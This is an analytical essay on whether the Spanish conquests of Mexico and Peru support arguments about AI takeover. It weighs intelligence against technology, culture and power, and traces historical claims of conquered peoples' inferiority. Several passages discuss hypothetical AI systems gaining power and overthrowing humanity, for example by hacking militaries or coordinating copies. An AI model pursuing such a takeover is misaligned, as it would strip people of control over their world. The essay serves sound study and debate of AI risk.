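# Intelligence, technology and culture in analogies between conquest and AI takeover

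## What is the conquest analogy, and what is the objection to it?

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humanity. A conquest analogy draws a lesson about AI takeover from a case in which one human society conquered another. A popular example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century. The lesson is usually a warning that a small group with the right advantages can defeat a very large one, so humanity should not count on its numbers. Critics question which advantages let the Spanish win, and whether those advantages had much to do with intelligence.

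### The two conquests

The Mexica were the people of Tenochtitlan, an island city of about 200,000 where Mexico City now stands. They led the alliance that most books call the Aztec Empire, which ruled several million people. In February 1519 Hernán Cortés left Cuba for the mainland with eleven ships. He had about 500 men according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), and nearer 600 according to a college textbook from Macmillan.

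Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. In May 1520 he marched back to the coast, defeated about 900 Spaniards whom the governor of Cuba had sent to stop him, and added the survivors to his force. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Mexica drove the Spanish out of the city, killing between 800 and 1,200 of them. Cortés came back and began a siege on 26 May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 local allies. The city fell on 13 August 1521, two and a half years after he had left Cuba.

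Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire, which was larger than the Aztec Empire, in 1532. Kokotajlo puts his force at 168 soldiers, while *From AGI to Superintelligence* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) puts it at about 300. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, that November, and in 1533 the Spanish killed him and occupied the capital, Cuzco. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536, and the conquerors fought a civil war among themselves. Spain did not complete its control until 1572.

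### Why writers on AI cite them

An AI system that turned against people would start out as software on somebody's computers, with no army or territory, and would face eight billion humans. Writers who take the danger seriously point to Cortés and Pizarro as evidence that a poor starting position does not rule out victory. Cortés led five hundred men against an empire of perhaps five million people, so he was outnumbered ten thousand to one. His men were an ocean away from home, in a part of the world that Europeans had known about for less than thirty years. He spoke none of the local languages and, according to Macmillan, depended on an interpreter, Malinali, a girl whom a local chief had given him.

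The one-in-ten-thousand figure fits Cortés's landing in 1519, but by the siege of 1521 the great majority of the soldiers on his side were local people. "A few hundred men beat an empire" is therefore a poor description of how the campaign ended.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the conquest story to illustrate the power of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. He thinks that whoever controls such a system could probably overthrow a government that lacks one, by hacking its military, persuading its generals or outcompeting it economically. He cites Cortés and Pizarro as historical examples, writing that they had no god-like power but that their better technology and greater strategic and diplomatic cunning were enough.

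*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, likens Cortés's "technological and tactical edge" to the possible superiority of smarter-than-human AI systems. The comparison also offers some hope, because the Mexica came close to beating Cortés, who moved early for fear that another European would get there first. Competing AI systems might also strike too soon, and humans could then defeat the first ones that try.

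The best-known recent version of the analogy is a parable in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An Aztec warrior watches the first Spanish ship approach the shore and wonders aloud whether the strangers might have a stick that kills a man when they point it at him. His companion finds this ridiculous and demands to know exactly how the strangers could win, given how few warriors fit on a boat. The moral is that a stronger opponent may win by means the loser has never thought of, so asking exactly how it would win is the wrong test. Grace Byron's Washington Post review, excerpted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), accurately describes the scene as one of "Aztec warriors unaware of guns". This matters here because the warriors lack knowledge of a weapon, not intelligence.

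### The inference, step by step

As an argument about intelligence, the analogy runs like this:

1. A side with a certain advantage won against much larger numbers.
2. That advantage was superior intelligence, or came from superior intelligence.
3. AI will be more intelligent than humans.
4. So AI could overpower humanity, even though humans have the numbers.

The conclusion is only that AI *could* take over. The conquests have no bearing on whether an AI system would want to.

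The argument depends most on step 2. Step 1 is about Spaniards and step 3 is about machines, so step 1 is relevant to step 3 only if AI will have the same thing that helped the Spanish. If the Spanish had won purely because of smallpox, the lesson for AI would be about germs, and an AI system's intelligence would be irrelevant.

Writers sometimes leave step 2 unstated. Aschenbrenner credits the Spanish with technology and cunning, then adds, "Superintelligence might look similar." A reader could take him to be assuming step 2, that technology and cunning are outward signs of intelligence. A more charitable reading is that a superintelligence would acquire better technology in its own way. He argues for that separately, since he expects a billion automated scientists to compress a century of research into years. On this reading, the conquests show only what a technological and strategic lead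 can do, and the claim that AI will get such a lead needs other evidence.

### The objection

Critics deny step 2. They argue that the Mexica and the Incas were no less intelligent than their conquerors. The Spanish had steel, gunpowder, horses and ocean-going ships, none of which Cortés or Pizarro had invented. They carried diseases to which the local population had no immunity. They also found allies, because the Aztec Empire was "riddled with independent enclaves" that the Mexica had never managed to conquer, according to Macmillan's *The Fall of the Aztecs*. And they were lucky in their timing. Even some people who use the analogy agree that the conquered peoples were intelligent. Kokotajlo, for example, calls the conquistadors' enemies "pretty smart".

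A critic can make this denial in a strong form, that the two sides did not differ in intelligence, or in a weak form, that nobody has shown they did. The weak form is enough, because anyone who offers the conquest as evidence about intelligence has to show that intelligence made the difference. The victory alone doesn't show this. If the only reason to think the Spanish were more intelligent is that they won, then explaining the win by their intelligence is circular.

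Because step 2 includes the words "or came from superior intelligence", a defender could reply that steel and gunpowder decided the conquest but took intelligence to invent. Cortés's men invented neither, however, and gunpowder came from China, not Europe. Nor do clever inventors in one place show that people elsewhere were less intelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a related point when they distinguish intelligence from power. They observe that modern humans already look "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors before technology, and that biology is not the reason.

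The objection weakens the case for worrying about AI less than it might seem. If the Spanish and the peoples they conquered were about equally intelligent, the conquests cannot show what a difference in intelligence would do. They are like a drug trial in which both groups of patients happened to receive the same dose. One group may have recovered faster for other reasons, but the trial would give no evidence about whether the drug works. Concluding from the objection that AI is safe is therefore the same mistake as concluding from Cortés that AI is dangerous because it will be smart.

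The objection doesn't affect step 3 either, because that step is a forecast about machines, which nothing that happened in sixteenth-century Mexico could confirm or refute. Step 4 may also be true for reasons that have nothing to do with the Spanish. Yudkowsky and Soares give one such reason by comparison with chess: everybody can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict which moves it will play. Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* doesn't require the machines to be smarter than humans. He asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities in research and planning worked together to overthrow humanity, and he thinks people would be in trouble. Either argument could be wrong, but the intelligence of the Mexica is not a reason to reject it.

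### Four different advantages

Words like "superior" and "advanced" cause much of the confusion because they can mean several different things. The Spanish had some advantages, and critics of the analogy deny only that greater intelligence was one of them.

An intelligence gap is a difference in individuals' ability to learn, reason and plan, apart from the knowledge and tools they have inherited. Humans and chimpanzees are a clear example, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home, with human teachers and books, still does not learn to read. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reports an argument that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, mainly because humans are more intelligent, and so humans should be as wary of building something smarter than themselves as chimpanzees should have been of building humans. The "mainly" is debatable, because humans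 also have language, large groups and tools developed over thousands of years. But the comparison does involve a real difference between minds, which the Spanish conquests, if the critics are right, did not.

A technology gap is a difference in tools and technical knowledge, whatever its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a military adviser in 1825 who learns that a portal is about to open to the year 2025. The adviser cannot guess what weapons will come through, but he should still expect to lose. He is as intelligent as any general on the other side, but he was born before their weapons were invented. It is easy to switch between a technology gap and an intelligence gap without noticing. In an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, a guest talks about an AI that would be to humans as humans are to ants, and that could therefore develop technologies hard to imagine now. The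 host replies that this reminds him of people with guns meeting people with swords, which is a technology gap rather than the intelligence gap the guest described.

Tools come mostly from accumulated culture, meaning the knowledge, skills, tools and institutions that people build up over generations and pass on by learning. Yudkowsky and Soares give a helpful example, in which a blacksmith of a thousand years ago is sent the blueprint for a simple refrigerator. Compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it, so a machine that compresses air, runs tepid water past it to carry off the heat, and then lets the air expand will produce air colder than the water. The blacksmith could build the machine but would be astonished when cold air came out, because nobody in his day knew the law that connects pressure and temperature. The example is meant to show what it is like to face something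 that knows more about reality than one's whole civilisation does. It does show this, but the person who sends the blueprint need not be a genius, or even as bright as the blacksmith, because she learned the law at school.

People can narrow a technology gap without acquiring the accumulated culture that produced the technology. A Mexica warrior who took a steel sword from a dead Spaniard narrowed the gap a little, but he still did not know how to smelt iron and could not replace the sword when it broke.

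The last of the four is an experience advantage: one side knows from earlier cases how such encounters tend to go, and the other does not. According to Macmillan, Cortés had spent his twenties fighting in the conquest of Cuba and elsewhere in the Caribbean, so by the time he landed in Mexico he had already met people who had never dealt with Europeans. It is harder to establish how little the Mexica knew. *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a post that lists guesses to check against the history books, gives a 90% probability that Cortés had significantly more relevant information than the Aztec leaders, who would not have heard what the Spanish had done on Hispaniola. This is plausible, but it is a forecast rather than a finding. An experience advantage can look a lot like brilliance to the side that lacks it. When Pizarro reached Peru in 1532, he could also learn from Cortés's conquest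 of Mexico.

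## What does "intelligence" mean in arguments about AI risk?

People who claim that AI will be more intelligent than humans could mean either of two things. In the narrow sense, intelligence is an individual mind's own ability to learn, reason and plan, and an intelligence gap between two sides is a difference in this ability. In the wide sense, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many settings by any means, including technology, organisation and persuasion. A hermit who solves very hard puzzles but owns nothing and has no one to listen to him is highly intelligent in the narrow sense but much less so in the wide sense.

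Technology, accumulated culture and coordination could be parts of intelligence or products of it. If having better weapons is part of being more intelligent, then showing that an AI system is more intelligent than humanity requires first showing that it has better weapons. If weapons are a product of intelligence, a very intelligent AI system could start with none. It would need time, materials and probably human help to make them, and people might stop it.

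### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), bases its definition on what the many existing ones have in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The paper also discusses a statement signed by 52 experts that lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly, which is roughly the narrow sense. Legg and Hutter prefer to define intelligence by what such abilities achieve, because a machine might get the same results from abilities that humans lack.

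To make this mathematical, they imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent will notice after a while and switch. The formula adds up how well the agent does in every possible game of this general kind:

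Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far, so it could be a program or a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule for how likely each observation and reward is after any given history.
- E is the set of all environments that have computable rules and a total reward of at most 1.
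- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. The weight halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Full marks in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits therefore add about a thousandth to the score, and full marks at 20 bits add about a millionth. Legg and Hutter weight the environments this way to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but we would not usually consider 58 an intelligent guess.

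Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can do only one thing. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher. However, nobody can work out the exact score of any real system, because no program can calculate K in general.

The weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting matters for AI risk because wars and political struggles are complicated environments, so they would contribute almost nothing to the score. An agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and fairly well in many complicated ones, but those need not include a war.

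Legg and Hutter treat culture as part of the agent's environment. Every agent faces the same environments, so a sword in one of them is available to all, and no agent starts with better tools. Legg and Hutter remark that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, but they judge an agent only by its behavior. An agent that already knows metallurgy when the test begins will therefore do better in some environments than an equally quick learner that doesn't. Their measure excludes the advantage of inherited tools but includes that of inherited knowledge, as long as the knowledge is stored in the agent itself.

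John McCarthy, a founder of the field of AI, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" makes this stricter than defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because it excludes abilities that come from muscles, money or the command of an army.

### Yudkowsky on chimpanzees, guns and persuasion

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering the future towards preferred outcomes, as Deep Blue steered the chessboard towards positions where it won. "Cross-domain" means doing this in many fields. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes engineers from natural selection, which also works across many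 fields but needs vast numbers of trials.

The cross-domain part matters a lot when two sides fight. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky (2008), points out that Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue easily if the rules had let him kick the computer off the table. Deep Blue could not have predicted or resisted this, because its program covered only chess.

Yudkowsky also describes intelligence more loosely, as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds, persuade people to buy the bonds and invent guns. He counts both a salesman's persuasiveness and a physicist's cleverness as intelligence, though many people would say that these are quite different gifts and that only the physicist's is intelligence.

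This is easier to accept if one compares humans with chimpanzees instead of with each other. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a follow-up to the 2008 post, Yudkowsky observes that all the data on the market value of IQ compare humans with other humans. He then asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. Compared with a chimpanzee, the salesman and the physicist are both brilliant at selling bonds and at physics.

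The chimpanzee comparison does not isolate intelligence in the narrow sense, though, and Yudkowsky knows this. *New report*, the post announcing his 2013 paper, lists among its topics how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from humans being individually smarter, and how much from a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate knowledge. Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, has argued that individual intelligence explains less of the gap than people tend to think.

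Yudkowsky treats the ability to invent a gun as part of intelligence and the gun itself as a product of it. Coordination is harder to classify. He explains in a footnote that he writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, so a company or an army can count as a single intelligence, and how well its members work together is part of how intelligent it is.

### Prediction, steering and superpowers

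Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is working out what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome.

Developers have a good way to measure prediction. As the book's online supplement explains in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they have an AI system assign probabilities to outcomes and score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the system loses one point if it gave the true outcome a probability of one half, two points for one quarter, and about ten for one in a thousand, so a confident mistake loses many points. Steering has no such convenient score. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can measure optimisation power on a real-world problem.

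A system that steers can use whatever works, including technology and allies, as a means to its end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers", which are tasks that would matter strategically if an AI system were far better at them than humans: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. The list includes skill at developing technology and winning people over, but not technology or followers themselves. Bostrom likewise regards language, technology and complex societies as products of humans' modest advantage in general intelligence over other animals.

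These writers count the ability to get guns, or to get other people to use theirs, as intelligence, but none of them would call somebody intelligent merely for owning a gun. In practice, it is hard to distinguish being able to get guns from having them, because the usual evidence that people can get things is that they have done so.

### Patel: was Stalin the most intelligent person ever?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, recalls telling somebody that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel grants that these men are competent and clever, but says nobody who talks about superintelligence means "Trump, but more so".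 He concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Intelligence can instead mean skill with abstract concepts, which is close to the narrow sense. Under this definition, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Physicists, for example, don't run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

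Patel thinks that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. Patel thinks Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong intuitions because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning in isolation.

Patel also wants to analyse groups and individuals separately. He cites the economist Garett Jones for the finding that a person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, while a nation's average IQ strongly predicts how well the nation does (critics dispute the national data). He attributes the difference to spillovers from intelligence, since smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as large as making semiconductors. For example, Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure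 steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire.

Patel accepts that AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But companies currently make AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI system to outthink everyone. People could still lose control of the world to automated firms.

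The Stalin example refutes the loose definition Patel gave in conversation, but it is weaker against the formula. Legg and Hutter's test would put Stalin into a huge number of environments, nearly all of them without a Communist Party to take over, and there is no reason to think he would get the top score. They noticed a similar problem themselves, writing that if an animal's success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. But answering Patel this way means accepting his main point, because a high score on a test that leaves out the party and the state doesn't predict who will have power in a world that contains them.

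His remark about physicists is weaker evidence because it compares humans with other humans, who differ rather little in intelligence compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Similarly, height may not predict who scores most among professional basketball players, but a team of five-year-olds would still lose to them.

In a forum reply to Patel's essay, one reader argued that his account of power would not apply to AI. Humans have to combine different people's abilities, because a great physicist may understand little about society and a president may not know what physics makes possible. Power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. An AI system could have both kinds of understanding, and it could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals together, which would be a group in Patel's sense and a highly intelligent one.

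This reply is good but incomplete. If trust is scarce between people but easy to establish between copies of an AI system, then AI systems may gain one of the main sources of power with almost no effort. They would not gain another source, authority over humans, and at the start humans would own all the computers the copies ran on. The reply also depends on copies of one system keeping the same goals while doing different work.

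Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, use the importance of groups to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that human intelligence is collective, built from shared language, cooperation and learning across generations, so it is a mistake to compare an AI system with one person sitting the same exam. They are right about the exam, but their further claim that AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate or negotiate is out of date. Developers now run AI agents in large teams, so the fair comparison is between human groups and groups of AI systems.

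### Narayanan and Kapoor: power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the discussion would be clearer without the word "intelligence". They argue that comparisons of intelligence between species are not well defined, let alone measurable on a single scale. In their view, the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They split the worry about AI into two steps, first that growing capabilities may give AI systems more and more power, and second that this growing power may lead to a loss of human control.

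Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, so they think any safeguard has to weaken either the link between capability and power or the link between power and harm. In their telling, people who worry about superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will get power whatever anyone does, and so try to make sure that it won't use its power against humans. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from getting dangerous amounts of power. They recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system access only to what its task requires.

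Narayanan and Kapoor count the tools that people use, including AI, as part of human capability. They therefore compare AI systems with people who have AI to help them, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. Chess is an exception, because a person using a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. In particular, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

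They are right that power is what matters in a takeover. An AI takeover would be just as bad if the systems had scored badly on tests of reasoning. But comparing AI systems with people who have AI to help them assumes that the AI would actually help. In a takeover, some of the AI systems that people rely on would be working against them. People could defend themselves with other AI systems, but the outcome would depend on whether those systems were as capable as the attackers and could be trusted.

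The importance of technology doesn't imply that minds are unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of modern humans with their ancestors shows how much technology adds, but it can't show what better brains would add, because the two groups' brains hardly differ.

### Is "the more intelligent side wins" true by definition?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals by any means, then when two sides want incompatible things, the side that gets its way has apparently shown more intelligence. "The more intelligent side wins" would then mean only that the side better able to win wins, so no battle could be evidence for or against it.

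*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that defining intelligence as prediction and steering assumes the conclusion, because any sufficiently intelligent system is then by definition an agent that shapes the world. The review points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps predicts commute times but can't clear the traffic.

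This would be a serious problem if Yudkowsky and Soares inferred from a system's skill at prediction that it must also steer. But dividing intelligence into prediction and steering makes that inference easier to question. The post *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* praises the division partly because it sees plenty of room to make AI better at predicting without making it want to do much else. Whether future AI systems will steer depends on what companies build. Many are building agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which is a better reason to expect steering than any definition of intelligence.

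A different answer to the circularity about winning is to measure intelligence before the contest. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, considers a chess game against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who would probably beat an amateur even if he gave up a rook before the first move. We base this prediction on his earlier games, and it could turn out to be false. If top players regularly lost to amateurs after giving up a single pawn, we would conclude that skill counts for little compared with material. The number of pieces Carlsen can give up and still win is also a rough measure of how much better he is.

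Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that amateurs should suspect they have missed something when Carlsen makes a move that looks terrible. They call a player "efficient" relative to an opponent who can't predict any of the ways in which the player's moves fall short. Slightly better players don't qualify, because they still make blunders that their opponents can spot. If an AI system were efficient relative to humans in war and politics, any plan that relied on it overlooking something obvious would fail. If it kept making obvious blunders in those fields, it would not be efficient.

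This defence works only if intelligence is separate from resources. Yudkowsky tried to separate them in 2008 by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He wrote that a better general can win with fewer troops, but that when two equally intelligent sides fight, the wealthier one will usually win. The more intelligent side can therefore lose, so the claim that it tends to win is no longer empty. Legg and Hutter similarly separate intelligence from luck. In one of their examples, a man repeatedly offers you a ten-dollar note and asks "Yes or no?" You have learned that "yes" gets you the money, so you say "yes" to the thirteenth note, and he shoots you. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed given what you know.

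The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post that dividing by "resources" makes little sense, because any result depends on many inputs and the hard part is deciding which of them to call intelligence. Yudkowsky largely conceded this in his follow-up and settled for ranking minds by how well they perform with the same resources.

Another reader asked whether the word "resources" makes the definition circular again. A diamond is useless to somebody dying of thirst in a desert, so a resource seems to be whatever an intelligent agent can use, and then each word is defined in terms of the other. A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* avoids this by defining a resource as something that can serve several goals but, once used for one, is no longer available for the others. This definition doesn't mention intelligence, and it covers troops, steel and computing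 time.

Knowledge is not a resource in this sense, because an army that uses its knowledge of metallurgy to make swords still has that knowledge afterwards. If we compare two sides with equal resources, the side that inherited better knowledge will tend to do better, and we will rank it as more intelligent even if its people learn and reason no better than their opponents. Carlsen's strength also comes partly from inherited knowledge, since he has studied openings that other players worked out over centuries. The chess example therefore shows that the wide sense of intelligence need not be circular, but we learn nothing from it about intelligence in the narrow sense.

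Chess skill is also unusually easy to measure. Carlsen's rating comes from many games under the same rules, and it predicts his results in more games of the same kind. For AI systems, the measurements available before any struggle for power come mostly from tests in fields like mathematics and coding. Those scores don't depend on who would win the struggle, so using them to predict the winner would not be circular. The prediction could still be wrong if Patel is right that skill at such tasks has little to do with power.

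## Who argued that conquest proves superior intelligence, and how were they answered?

Step 2 of the conquest analogy holds that the Spanish won because they were more intelligent, or because of something that superior intelligence had given them. Spanish scholars were already arguing about this while Cortés was alive. Later writers cited the American climate, skull volumes and IQ test results as evidence that the conquered peoples had worse minds. Few of them relied on the victory alone, but their evidence was usually either not about intelligence in the narrow sense or not about the people Cortés and Pizarro fought.

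### Sepúlveda's natural masters

Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, in *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, defended Spain's wars in the Americas against the priests who condemned them. He was a priest himself, a translator of Aristotle and the royal chronicler. He wrote the work in the mid-1540s as a dialogue between Democrates, who speaks for him, and a skeptical German named Leopold.

Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the reason to direct their own lives. Sepúlveda applied this to whole peoples. He argued that those who surpass the rest in "prudence and intelligence" are natural masters, that those who are strong but slow-witted are natural slaves, and that masters may justly make war on slaves who refuse to obey. The quoted phrase comes from *Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda*, an excerpt on the teaching website Digital History. The translation in Columbia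 College's *The New World* has "prudence and talent" instead. Both phrases differ somewhat from what a psychologist would call intelligence, because Sepúlveda's idea of prudence included good conduct and sound government.

He therefore used intelligence to justify conquest more than he inferred it from conquest, and most of his evidence was not about battles. He noted that Spain had produced Seneca, Lucan and Averroes. He claimed that the Indians had no alphabet or written laws, kept only a vague memory of their past in paintings, and sacrificed human beings and ate their flesh.

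Sepúlveda also argued from the fighting. He wrote that thousands upon thousands of Indians had fled "like women" from fewer than a hundred Spaniards. Castilla Urbano (2010), in *El Democrates secundus de Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, ¿retórica o ideología?*, quotes what the full treatise adds about Mexico. Sepúlveda grants that the Mexica were considered the most prudent and bravest of the Indians, but accuses them of cowardice, ineptitude and crudeness when Cortés conquered them. He says that when Cortés put Moctezuma in chains, they cared about anything except taking up arms to free their king.

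Sepúlveda's charge of cowardice doesn't fit the Mexica's expulsion of the Spanish from Tenochtitlan in 1520. He was badly placed to judge, since he had never been to the Americas, as DeLong points out in *Disrupting the Discourse of Conquest*, and his information seems to have come from the winners. In his dialogue, Leopold's doubts begin when he sees Cortés walk past in Prince Philip's palace and discusses Cortés's deeds with friends, and Democrates appeals to reports he has recently read about the conquest of Mexico. Sepúlveda also put the Indians' flight down to timidity even though he knew they had no iron, which he counted among the benefits Spain had brought them.

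Sepúlveda dismissed evidence in the Indians' favour. The theologian Francisco de Vitoria had argued in 1539 that they plainly had the use of reason, since they had orderly cities, magistrates, laws, crafts and trade. Sepúlveda answered that bees and spiders also make things no human can copy, and that houses and commerce show only that the Indians are not bears or monkeys. He also counted Mexico's elected kings against the Indians. Because they could have ended their monarchy whenever a king died and never did, he concluded that they must have been born to serve, though he advised Spaniards to put up patiently with a bad king of their own.

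He was just as inconsistent about defeat. He seems to have taken losing to a stronger army as a sign of courage in Spaniards but of inferiority in Indians. In an earlier work he had praised as glorious the end of Numantia and Saguntum, two towns in ancient Spain that fell to Rome and Carthage respectively.

Castilla Urbano argues that Sepúlveda did not think the Indians' inferiority was permanent. Sepúlveda wrote that Indians who had accepted Spanish laws, letters and religion already differed from their former selves almost as much as humans differ from beasts, and he expected Spain to give them more freedom as they became more civilised. This is an odd thing to believe about natural slaves. If some years of instruction could close the gap, then the gap was in accumulated culture, and the Indians had no trouble learning.

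### Las Casas at Valladolid

Bartolomé de las Casas was a Dominican friar who once held Indians as forced labourers and later became their best-known defender. In 1550 and 1551 a royal council met at Valladolid to consider his case and Sepúlveda's. According to DeLong, the council compared the two men's written defences rather than having them argue face to face. Sepúlveda submitted a short summary of his treatise, leaving out its comparison of Indians to monkeys. Las Casas had written 550 pages of Latin in 63 chapters, and Hanke (1942), in *La controversia entre Las Casas y Sepúlveda en Valladolid, 1550-1551*, reports that he read all of it to the council.

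Las Casas left Aristotle's theory unchallenged but argued that it did not apply, because the word "barbarian" had several meanings. It could mean people who behave with savage cruelty, as Las Casas thought many conquistadors did, people who have no writing, or people who are not Christians. Aristotle's theory covered only barbarians who lack reason and cannot govern themselves. Las Casas thought such people were rare accidents of nature who might be born anywhere but could never make up a whole nation. The Mexica had cities, courts and laws, so they clearly governed themselves.

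He also applied the argument to Spain. Roman writers had called the ancient Spaniards barbarians, so by Sepúlveda's reasoning Rome had been right to conquer them and they had been wrong to resist. Sepúlveda could hardly accept this, because he was proud of Numantia's resistance to Rome.

DeLong quotes another work in which Las Casas describes the Indians as submissive, patient and free of guile, and so delicate that they die easily from work or illness. DeLong complains that this belittles them too, and it is certainly a poor description of the Mexica, who had built an empire by war. Neither Las Casas nor his opponent makes much allowance for people who fought intelligently and lost.

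The council never endorsed Sepúlveda's arguments, but Spain continued its wars of conquest. The universities of Salamanca and Alcalá had already refused to approve his treatise, a refusal Hanke attributes mainly to Las Casas's influence. The government banned publication of the treatise, which did not appear in print until 1892.

### From climate to skulls

In the eighteenth century the argument moved from law to natural history. Cornelius de Pauw, a Dutch clergyman who never saw America, argued in *Recherches philosophiques sur les Américains* (1768) that its damp climate had stunted everything that lived there, including human minds. As part of his evidence, he claimed that no American language had words for numbers above three.

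The Scottish historian William Robertson wrote in *The History of America* (1777) that human beings start out the same everywhere and that their talents depend on the society they grow up in. But he ranked societies by their tools and institutions, and he refused to class the Mexica and the Incas with the civilised nations because they had no iron and few domestic animals. He was judging their technology and accumulated culture, though a reader could easily mistake this for a judgement about their intelligence.

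Francisco Javier Clavijero answered both of them in *Storia antica del Messico* (1780–81). He was a Jesuit from Veracruz, living in Italy because Spain had expelled his order, and unlike de Pauw he knew Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. He listed its words for numbers, which go up into the millions. He defended the painted books, which Sepúlveda had dismissed, as historical records. He had also taught Indian students and insisted that, with proper schooling, they could become philosophers and mathematicians like anyone else. Some critics pointed to the poor and uneducated Indians of his day, and Clavijero replied that nobody who met the Greeks then living under Ottoman rule would guess that their ancestors included Plato. His comparison shows that a conquest can cause the condition that people later use to explain it.

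Samuel Morton, a Philadelphia physician, took skull size as a measurable guide to intellect. For *Crania Americana* (1839) he filled skulls with seed, then measured the seed's volume. The skulls he classed as Caucasian averaged 87 cubic inches, and those he classed as American averaged 82.

Morton's own measurements contradict him. In his 1849 catalogue, the Peruvian skulls average 75 cubic inches and the Mexican ones 79, while those of what he called the "barbarous tribes" average 84. If skull size measured intelligence, the people who ran the Inca Empire would have been less intelligent than the peoples Morton considered savages. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later accused Morton of unconsciously biasing his results, but a team that remeasured nearly half of the skulls in 2011 found his measurements mostly accurate. Even accurate measurements don't support his conclusion, because skull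 size varies with body size and climate, and Morton had no separate measure of intelligence to check it against.

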